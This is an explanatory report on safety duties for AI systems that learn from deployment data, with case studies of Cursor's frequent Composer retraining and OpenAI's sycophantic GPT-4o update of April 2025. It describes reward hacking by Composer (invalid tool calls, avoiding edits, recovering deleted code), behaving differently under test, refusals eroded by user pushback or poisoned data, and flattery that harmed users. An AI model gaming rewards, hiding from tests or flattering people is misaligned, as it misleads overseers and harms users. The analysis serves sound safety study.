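# Safety obligations for AI systems that keep learning from deployment data

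## How AI systems learn after release, and four duties for those who run them

Many AI systems keep changing after release. The companies that build them collect data from users, such as conversations, clicks and corrections, and train the systems further on part of it, so the version someone uses in June may differ from the one testers examined in March. Engineers call this *continual learning*, which means repeatedly updating a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after release, using data from its use and without retraining it from scratch. This keeps a system current, but it also makes safety tests less informative about the product people are using, because a test result describes only the version tested.

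Safety obligations for AI systems that keep learning after release have to cover later changes as well as the original product. Four duties recur in research on AI and in the rules for older technologies such as medical devices and aircraft. The company must test each changed version before it replaces the old one, run a second, independent check, give users a way to correct or stop the system, and get a named person's approval before any change goes live.

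### From training to release

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a parameter, or weight, and training sets its value. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model learning to finish the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early answers are close to random. Training on millions of sentences then adjusts the parameters little by little until the model produces plausible words such as "right" or "around" more often.

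The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, divides AI development and deployment into six stages. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train the model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they reward good answers and penalise bad ones, alternating between this and testing until the model meets their specification. Next they build the model into a system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components. They then deploy the system, and in the last stage they monitor and update it, with no fixed end.

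Developers usually freeze a model before its final tests. A *frozen model* is one whose parameters do not change in use; medical regulators call it "locked" and drug regulators call it "static". A *checkpoint* is a saved version that the company can test, release or restore, and a *rollback* is the replacement of a released version with an earlier one. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists the evidence that builds up about a checkpoint over time: a benchmark report, a review by testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. All of this evidence refers to one exact set of parameters. The paper argues that losing this certification is the main drawback of learning in deployment, and that computing time matters less.

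Praising a chatbot during a conversation does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, but the provider can keep the conversation and train a later version on it. ChatGPT improves this way unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Training is on by default for personal plans, free or paid, and off for business and education plans and for companies that use OpenAI's models through its API, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

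### Three speeds of learning, and why memory is different

In *occasional retraining*, the provider gathers feedback from use for weeks or months, then trains, tests and releases a new version. Retraining from scratch is not continual learning, but the new version still learns from deployment data and still needs its own tests.

Other companies release *frequent checkpoints*, going through the same steps in days or hours. The coding assistant Cursor has shipped new versions as often as every five hours. Each update still has a distinct moment of release, so it can fail a test or a person can refuse it, but there is little time for either.

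*Online learning* removes that moment because the model changes while it serves users, with no separate release step. Chatbots do not generally work like this, but the systems that choose videos, products and advertisements often do. *CS3* (2026) calls the method widely adopted in industrial recommendation and describes how it usually works. The system shows items to users, waits to see how they respond, trains on the logs in real time and periodically copies the new parameters to the servers that answer the next requests. In the live experiment in *Gryphon-v2* (2026), a recommender received an update every ten minutes and had typically trained on events less than an hour old. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes an advertising model that serves over 400 million users at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The model trains continually and sends new parameters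 to its servers in real time. Nobody could review and approve each of these changes, so human control has to apply to something else, such as the limits on how far automatic updates may change the model.

Memory features and document lookup do not change a model's parameters. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or quotes an uploaded file, it reads from a separate store. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, uses "continual learning" more broadly, for any system whose behaviour adapts through its conversation history, memory store or parameters. Fazl Barez gives a practical reason to keep the term for parameters in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but there is no reliable way to remove a harmful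 pattern that training has written into the parameters. Rollback is the dependable remedy, though it also discards anything useful the model has learned in the meantime.

Memory also carries risks. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that poisoned summaries and memories can carry errors from one session to the next, and that a system's refusals can shift after it has passed a safety evaluation, even if its parameters haven't changed. The paper therefore recommends that operators keep versions of both memories and checkpoints and be able to audit the rollback of each separately. For the same reason, the term *update* has to cover any change to a deployed system's parameters, instructions, tools or safeguards.

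Models go out of date if a company freezes them to avoid these complications. A coding model frozen in January contains no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats the same mistake in a team's code however often the team corrects it. *Drift* is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the system's own behaviour, that makes earlier test results less valid. Freezing a model prevents changes in the model but not in the world. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, reject a general halt to updates because a system that never changes gradually loses its fit with its surroundings. In medicine or finance, this loss of fit is also a safety problem.

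### Four ways learning from use can do harm

A *feedback loop* arises when a model's outputs shape the data on which it later trains. An advertising model receives click data only for the advertisements it selects. If it wrongly infers that a customer has no interest in gardening, it shows no gardening advertisements and so collects no evidence of its mistake. *Unlocking Scaling Law in Industrial Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a loop that runs through two models on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. One model infers what users are interested in, the system logs those inferences, and a ranking model trains on the logs. Taobao's engineers present this loop as an advantage, but errors in the inferences can reach the ranking model in the same way. Kuaishou's engineers found that training only on advertisements already shown gave them too little data and did not serve their revenue goals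 well enough, so they added a separate system to estimate the value of other advertisements. Both cases show that feedback loops exist in very large commercial systems, though neither is evidence of harm to users.

*Forgetting* happens because new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it persists in modern language models, where it is usually called catastrophic forgetting. This matters for safety because a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and loses its ability to reason about patient privacy. Laboratory experiments have measured comparable losses.

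Engineers have partial remedies for forgetting. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in industry, describes mixing old examples in with new ones, penalising changes to parameters that earlier skills depend on, and confining new learning to small add-on modules. Each method must balance stability against plasticity, since a model that firmly retains what it knows learns new material less readily. The survey adds that many successive updates can reduce a model's ability to learn at all, so a method that protects safety training through one update may not work over fifty.

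*Poisoned data* is material that someone supplies to steer training. Anyone who knows that a system learns from its users can write messages intended to influence the next version. In an example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, an attacker sends a series of chemistry tutoring requests that each look harmless but together shift the model's refusals. A filter that judges one message at a time would flag few of them, if any. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses this deliberate route alongside the accidental unlearning of safety training. The two could produce the same behaviour, so an investigator would need a record of the training data to tell them apart.

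The remaining danger lies in the *reward signal*, the measure of success used in training. For a deployed product, this might be a thumbs-up, an accepted suggestion or a purchase. Training moves the model towards whatever raises the measure, including behaviour nobody wanted. In one case that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality and the model began to mention goblins more often. This was harmless, and the model was not learning live from its users. A reward based on user satisfaction raises a more serious problem, because people tend to dislike being refused.

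### The argument that safety tests expire

That problem is central to what Barez wrote in January 2026 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. Barez describes the established sequence as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and deploying it. A government institute can test a model M and write a report that stays informative because users also get M. Updates come in discrete steps, and each step is an occasion for a new evaluation. If the model learns while it is in service, the institute tests M but users get M′, then M″, with no obvious point at which one version ends and the next begins.

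Barez illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, it refuses to write malware and explains why. After release, it updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Users sometimes object to a refusal by saying, "I'm a security professional, I need this for penetration testing." Many of them are telling the truth, and others are just annoyed developers trying to finish a job. The model learns the statistical pattern that people who push back are usually legitimate, and over thousands of interactions it refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. CodeBot might also get better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it, or start behaving more cautiously whenever a conversation resembles a test.

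Like the test report, published documentation becomes outdated because it describes a version of the system that is no longer running. After an accident, investigators cannot easily tell whether the original training or the later learning was responsible. Continuous testing does not fully solve the problem, because the tests can enter the data from which the model learns, and it may then learn to pass them.

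CodeBot is a thought experiment, and Barez considered continual learning at scale fairly distant for the most advanced models. It does not show how fast refusals would erode, or whether they would erode at all at a careful company. But the main point, that evidence about one set of parameters is weaker evidence about a different set, does not depend on the speed. How much weaker depends on the product. Pacchiardi and colleagues would ideally test a system after every step of learning. They accept that this is possible where a system learns well-defined tasks, but consider it infeasible for a general-purpose assistant that adapts often and separately for each user. A company that ships one version to everybody is therefore much better placed to test its updates than one whose product develops differently for each customer.

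The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay offers four responses:

- limits on drift, which would keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of the version that testers evaluated and trigger a new evaluation if it strayed further;
- detailed logs of what the model learned from deployment, so that analysts can work out afterwards how its behaviour changed;
- separation of stable parts, which hold the safety behaviour, from parts that learn;
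- continuous certification, in which regulators watch the model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once.

"None of these are fully developed," Barez writes, and each has a gap. A limit on drift needs a measure of distance that tracks behaviour, but Pacchiardi and colleagues think it plausible that small differences in a learning system's state sometimes grow into large differences in behaviour, as they do in weather. Logs help only after harm has occurred. Separating safety from capability would need an architecture with a barrier between them, which current models lack. Continuous certification would give regulators far more access than a single audit does. Barez also hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could show whether the mechanisms behind refusal have survived an update, but current methods assume that the model doesn't change.

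### Who carries the duties, and what each is for

This section distinguishes three roles. The *provider* is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, called the "manufacturer" in device and machinery law. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital, a bank or an employer. The *operator* is whoever controls the system in use and its updates, which may be the provider, the deployer or both. For example, when a hospital buys a diagnostic system, the manufacturer controls the updates if it sends new versions over the internet, and the hospital controls them if it retrains the system on its own patients' data. Being a provider or a deployer has specific consequences under EU law.

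The division matters because the people who notice a failure often cannot reverse it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, calls for the safety case to specify how developers, integrators and operators divide the authority to approve versions and roll them back. A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Operators can also lose control of which version is running without noticing. During tests of a security tool in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), an automatic file migration replaced the weights partway through a run, with no action by any operator.

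*Validation of updates* means testing a changed version against stated safety and performance limits before it replaces the old one. It is mainly meant to detect forgetting, because repeating earlier tests can show that the model has lost a skill or no longer refuses requests it used to refuse. It can also expose poisoned data and bad reward signals, but only if someone tests for their effects. Jiang and colleagues propose basing release decisions on the risk of such regressions and keeping a rollback ready. A pass applies only to the version tested and is weak evidence about feedback loops, which develop after release as users respond to the model's output.

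*Redundant checking* adds a second, independent check on the system's outputs or updates that can catch what the first one misses. It mainly defends against poisoned data, which an attacker may have designed to pass the ordinary tests, and against slow changes that no single test detects. Independence is difficult to achieve. A monitor calibrated on the original release can overlook new kinds of failure as the model changes, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, and can raise false alarms about inputs the model has since learned to handle. Copies of the same model are not independent checks either. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that shared checkpoints can make robots at many sites fail in the same way.

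*User intervention* means that a person using or overseeing the system can correct it, stop it, refuse a change or return to an earlier version. It addresses harms that appear only in use, especially feedback loops and misdirected rewards. People can intervene sensibly only if they know that something has changed. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" when users cannot understand why the same input now produces a different output. A doctor who has learned over months when to trust a diagnostic system may be relying on experience of a version that no longer exists. Announcing every change would overwhelm the doctor with notices, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing changes above a threshold of importance. Intervention can also make a system worse if the system learns from corrections. CodeBot's users were intervening when they objected to its refusals, and their objections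 gradually weakened those refusals. Stopping the system or returning to an earlier version carries less of this risk, provided that the operator keeps records of these actions out of the training data.

*Manual release* is a rule that no update goes live until a named person has approved it. The duty guards against an automatic process that keeps optimising the wrong reward while all its own measurements improve, and it makes someone answerable for the decision. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* describes such a design. Four of its six stages run automatically in an isolated research environment, each cycle tries reversible changes that need few resources before changing the weights, and no model reaches users without human approval. The value of the approval depends on what the approver sees and how long they have to review it. A person could approve the rules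 for updating a recommender every ten minutes but could hardly examine each update, so a strict duty of manual release would in practice rule out online learning.

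## Cursor's coding assistant: a new version every five hours

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. A programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and a model called Composer reads the project's files, runs commands and edits the code. In March 2026 the company explained how it retrains Composer on its users' behaviour and releases a new version as often as every five hours. SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The product became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The company's main accounts of its training predate the sale and use the old name.

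### Tab: learning from accepted suggestions

Tab was the first model Cursor trained on live use. It is a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has plenty of data on which suggestions people accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe using this data to reduce unwanted suggestions. "RL" is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well.

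In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came almost entirely from interrupting people less.

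The training method needs fresh data. It relies on the policy gradient, a formula for how to change the parameters so that the average reward rises:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here θ stands for the parameters, J for the average reward, s for the state of the user's code, a for the suggestion, R for its reward, and π for the probability the model assigns to it. E is an average over suggestions from the current model. After one update, the logged suggestions come from an older model and the estimate is no longer exact. Engineers call data from the current version *on-policy*. To get more of it, Cursor has to release the new version to users, and for Tab each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain mention no safety or regression test between training and release.

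Cursor calls this "online RL", but it is a very fast case of frequent checkpoints, and so is Composer's training.

### The five-hour loop

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, gathering billions of tokens (words or parts of words) each cycle. Cursor converts these interactions into rewards, calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes. It then runs the new version against test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, the version goes live behind Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

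The five hours cover all these steps, so testing gets only part of that time, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how much. They justify the pace by the need for on-policy data. Even with such data, the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch. Training on an older version's data would be harder still and would make the model more likely to overdo a behaviour that has stopped helping.

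But on-policy data only has to come from the current version, which can be more than five hours old. Cursor could keep a version in service for a week, train on that week's data, and then test the result for two days while the old version stayed in use. Composer would go through fewer rounds of training each month. The five-hour cycle is therefore largely a choice about speed, and a rule requiring longer tests would slow Composer's improvement without making the method unworkable.

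The five-hour cycle may lengthen anyway. Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects future assistants to work alone for hours before a user looks at the result. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the team was shortening the cycle for now but would later have to lengthen it for this reason.

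Cursor uses live training to refine a model that already works. It first trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, where the model can attempt the same task many times and engineers can discard the failures. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, and a strange result disrupts that person's work. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides computing infrastructure for the training, said in the same interview that live training amounts to running A/B tests on users.

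### What the A/B results measure

An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Cursor used such tests to improve Composer 1.5 and reported that edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, margin of error or duration, and do not say how many updates separated the versions.

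These figures measure whether programmers kept the code, complained or had to wait. Cursor uses similar measures to test the software around its models. It tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of the assistant's changes still in the code after fixed intervals, and has a language model read users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. Neither measure would detect a security hole that the programmer had not noticed. Someone who asked for malware and got it would keep the code and not complain, so the test would count that as a success too. Because the measures also resemble the user responses on which Composer trains, a gain in them is weak evidence that the reward was well chosen.

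### Two cases of reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a model learns to raise its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or uses the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. Suppose that success earned 1, failure −1 and a discarded example 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt would earn −0.6 on average and an invalid call would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the problem or how long it lasted.

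The second case was subtler because the behaviour was partly desirable. Some of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, however rarely the model edited. Without intervention, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

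Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but Cursor chose the 25% threshold so that the model would stay silent when a suggestion was unlikely to help. With Composer, a similar gap in the reward made the product worse. An ordinary test of coding ability could easily miss this problem, because a model that asks too many questions may still write good code when it does edit.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

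Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, since the model can learn to exploit every part of the system that collects and scores data, but they argue that cheating is also harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the problem. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively gives developers a bug report.

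Cursor's later experience partly supports this. While training Composer 2.5 in simulation, the company deleted features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. When a user asks for a new feature, there is no deleted code to recover, so this trick would gain the model little in live training.

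The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. In both live cases it did not. Users who received a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor had thrown those examples away, so their annoyance did not affect the training. Real users can make a hack visible in the data, but someone still has to look for it. Cursor discovered the excess of clarifying questions through its own monitoring, and monitoring tools also detected the tricks in Composer 2.5's simulated training.

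Users are also poor judges of some harms. A security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and by then the feedback on the edit that introduced it has long since shaped later versions.

Research on follow-up messages gives some idea of how fast users' reactions can change a model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on whatever the user writes next. They calculate how probable each token of the model's answer was, first from the conversation up to that point and then with the user's next message added. The learning signal for a token is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

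A = log π(token | conversation, next message) − log π(token | conversation)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects. Given that objection, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, and training makes them rarer. If a follow-up message is unrelated to the response, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns little from it.

The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real conversations. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models by how often a judge prefers their answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test. A smaller version, Qwen3-4B, gained more on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. In another experiment, a simulated user preferred short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, the updated Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85% of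 comparisons. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour.

These were small models learning style from one consistent user, so refusals in a product with many users would not necessarily change as quickly. But the method has no safeguard that treats refusals differently. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and that follow-up messages may reward evasive or policy-violating answers. In the imaginary CodeBot case, a user's claim to be a security professional would be a relevant follow-up, and the method could well learn from it.

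### The loop and the four duties

**Validation of updates.** Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, so its practice matches this duty more clearly than any other. CursorBench takes its tasks from real sessions by the company's engineers. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, lists other test suites that cover ambiguous requests, instruction following, unwanted edits, code quality and user interruptions. None of these tests measures whether the model refuses to write malware or how often it introduces security holes. Cursor has also not published how large a regression would block a release.

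The tests have two further weaknesses. Cassano said that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in it, which is why Cursor makes its simulations as realistic as possible. Test material can also leak into the training data. The technical report says CursorBench avoids this problem completely. However, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed in July 2026 that an old copy of the company's code had accidentally entered the training data for that model, which Cursor built with SpaceX's AI unit. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor has since removed the data for future models.

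The pace of releases adds to the difficulty. Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months, and at one version every five hours, it could test more than 400 versions on the same tasks in three months. Repeated testing on that scale has statistical limits. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, each of which would need its own tests.

**Redundant checking.** Cursor compares versions on live traffic as well as on its benchmark. Naman Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that the live comparisons catch regressions the benchmark misses, such as output that looks correct to an automatic grader but works badly for a developer. The company looks for consistent movement across several measures. This second check is useful, but its independence is limited, since the same company runs it and it draws on user behaviour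 much as the reward does. It also begins only once some users have the new version. Cursor's accounts of the loop mention no outside reviewer.

**User intervention.** Users can keep their data out of training with Privacy Mode. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that Cursor may train on code, prompts and editor actions only when the mode is off. The mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can enforce it, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. Professional teams are therefore probably underrepresented in the data used to train Composer, although they may use the model.

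Privacy Mode doesn't let users control which version they receive. Jackson and colleagues do not mention notifying users of each update or letting them refuse one or stay on an earlier version. A programmer can still reject an edit, interrupt the assistant or choose another company's model. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports a deal that keeps OpenAI's models available. But if Privacy Mode is off, the rejection of an edit may become training data.

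User intervention also includes rollback by whoever oversees the system. Cursor saves checkpoints during training, so it should be technically able to restore an earlier version. But Jackson and colleagues do not say who could order this, what would trigger it or how quickly users would get the old version back. Cursor does sell this kind of protection to its customers. Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* describes Rollouts, a tool Cursor released in September 2026 that monitors software changes once they are in use, flags regressions and acts to restore a healthy state.

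Jackson and colleagues write, "If the results are good, we deploy the checkpoint." This could mean that an engineer studies the results or that a program compares them with a threshold. Releasing a version every five hours would require four or five decisions a day, some of them at night, so if a person had to approve each one, Cursor would need staff on call around the clock. Cursor has not named an approver or published a rule for when a person must step in.

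### Later models and similar products

It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 in May 2026 describes training in simulation and does not mention live updates. One new technique resembles the research on follow-up messages, except that Cursor writes the corrective hint itself and inserts it where the model went wrong. Grok 4.5 trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with the assistant, but its announcement does not mention the loop either. Cursor said then that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size. By November, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, featured Grok 4.7 as the in-house model.

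Other developers also train models on data from users, at various speeds. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trains its own models on data that users share and lets them opt out, and OpenAI has used thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes how the open-source project RLinf rebuilt live training for code completion. RLinf's system records a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds, so a good suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer takes longer than that to read it.

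## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: a human release decision that failed

Cursor's releases may be fully automatic, but in spring 2025 OpenAI put each ChatGPT update through several kinds of testing before people decided whether to release it, and one of those decisions went wrong. On 24 and 25 April the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two statements about the failure. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training, the tests and the decision in unusual detail, but it is the company's own account and contains no test scores.

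OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health. In one exchange reported by CNN, a user said they had stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an essay published through the OECD, repeats the exchange as a warning to companies that build health products on models they do not control.

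### How the new reward tipped the balance

GPT-4o did not learn while it served users. OpenAI retrained it occasionally, and had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined the promising ones in a single model and evaluated it for release.

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rated the model's answers. According to OpenAI, these signals assess whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

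The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

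candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w

Now suppose that two separate changes each shift a weight of 0.2 from the primary signal to approval. The candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, by 0.72 to 0.58, but the flattering answer scores higher after both, by 0.66 to 0.64. Training then makes flattery more common. Engineers who tested each change separately would not have seen this reversal.

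OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it presented its explanation as provisional. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for years but apparently had not used them in this way before. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so the new element may have been their use as a separate reward.

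In that first statement, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer, usually before they have acted on it. The person who stopped taking medication might well have rated the reply highly.

### Four kinds of checks and one decision

OpenAI's review had several layers, and most of them gave favourable results.

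| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, informally called "vibe checks" | Conversations between the model and staff who know the Model Spec well | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm caused by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
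| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new version |

None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered misuse by users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block releases.

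The testers' doubts were vague. Some worried more about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these doubts justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts.

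The favourable user data deserved less weight than it got, for the same reason as Cursor's A/B results. Thumbs ratings helped both to train the model and to judge it, so good results could have come from flattery rather than better answers. The expert testers judged the model against the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, so their check was more independent, even though they could not quantify what they had noticed.

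Treating an expert tester's doubt as a reason to run another test would be more workable than letting it stop a release. OpenAI does not say how often testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out well. If they felt that half of all new versions were slightly off, giving each tester a veto would block many good updates, and managers would soon find ways around the rule. Engineers could have tested the doubts about this update by asking the new and old versions to comment on a set of good and bad plans, then comparing how often each praised the bad ones. That would have taken far less time than training the model.

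The case also falls short of manual release in the strict sense, because OpenAI names no approver and writes throughout that "we" decided. It does not say whether the approver had a stake in shipping the product, or whether anyone had decided in advance what evidence would block the launch. Without such a rule, the approver had to weigh a feeling against encouraging figures, and unsurprisingly went with the figures.

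### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began fully reverting to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

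Users had the faulty version for three to five days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI. The rollback worked because an acceptable earlier version was still available, but it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. The two-step response, new instructions followed by a rollback, is a useful model for other operators because new instructions can reach users in hours, while a safe change of parameters takes longer.

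Users had little chance to protect themselves. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. People could write custom instructions asking for blunter answers, but only if they realised that the model's praise had become less meaningful. This is the update opacity that Ferrario and Hatherley describe, in a product that many people used for personal advice.

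### The promised reforms

In the longer statement, OpenAI promised to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good;
- add an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which volunteers try a version and comment before its release;
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing;
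- improve its offline tests and A/B experiments, and add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first statement had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to let users choose among several default personalities.

The first promise matters most, because under it OpenAI would block the April update if the same evidence came up again. It is also hard for outsiders to verify. A launch that the company quietly blocks leaves no public trace, while anyone can see whether OpenAI publishes release notes or offers several personalities. OpenAI set no deadlines in either statement and named no one outside the company who would check. A law could require deadlines and outside checks, and several laws now cover updates to models like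 GPT-4o.

### The EU: one model, however often it changes

The EU's AI Act has special rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Stricter duties apply to the most capable of these, called models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The Act's rules for high-risk systems are separate, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed them until at least December 2027.

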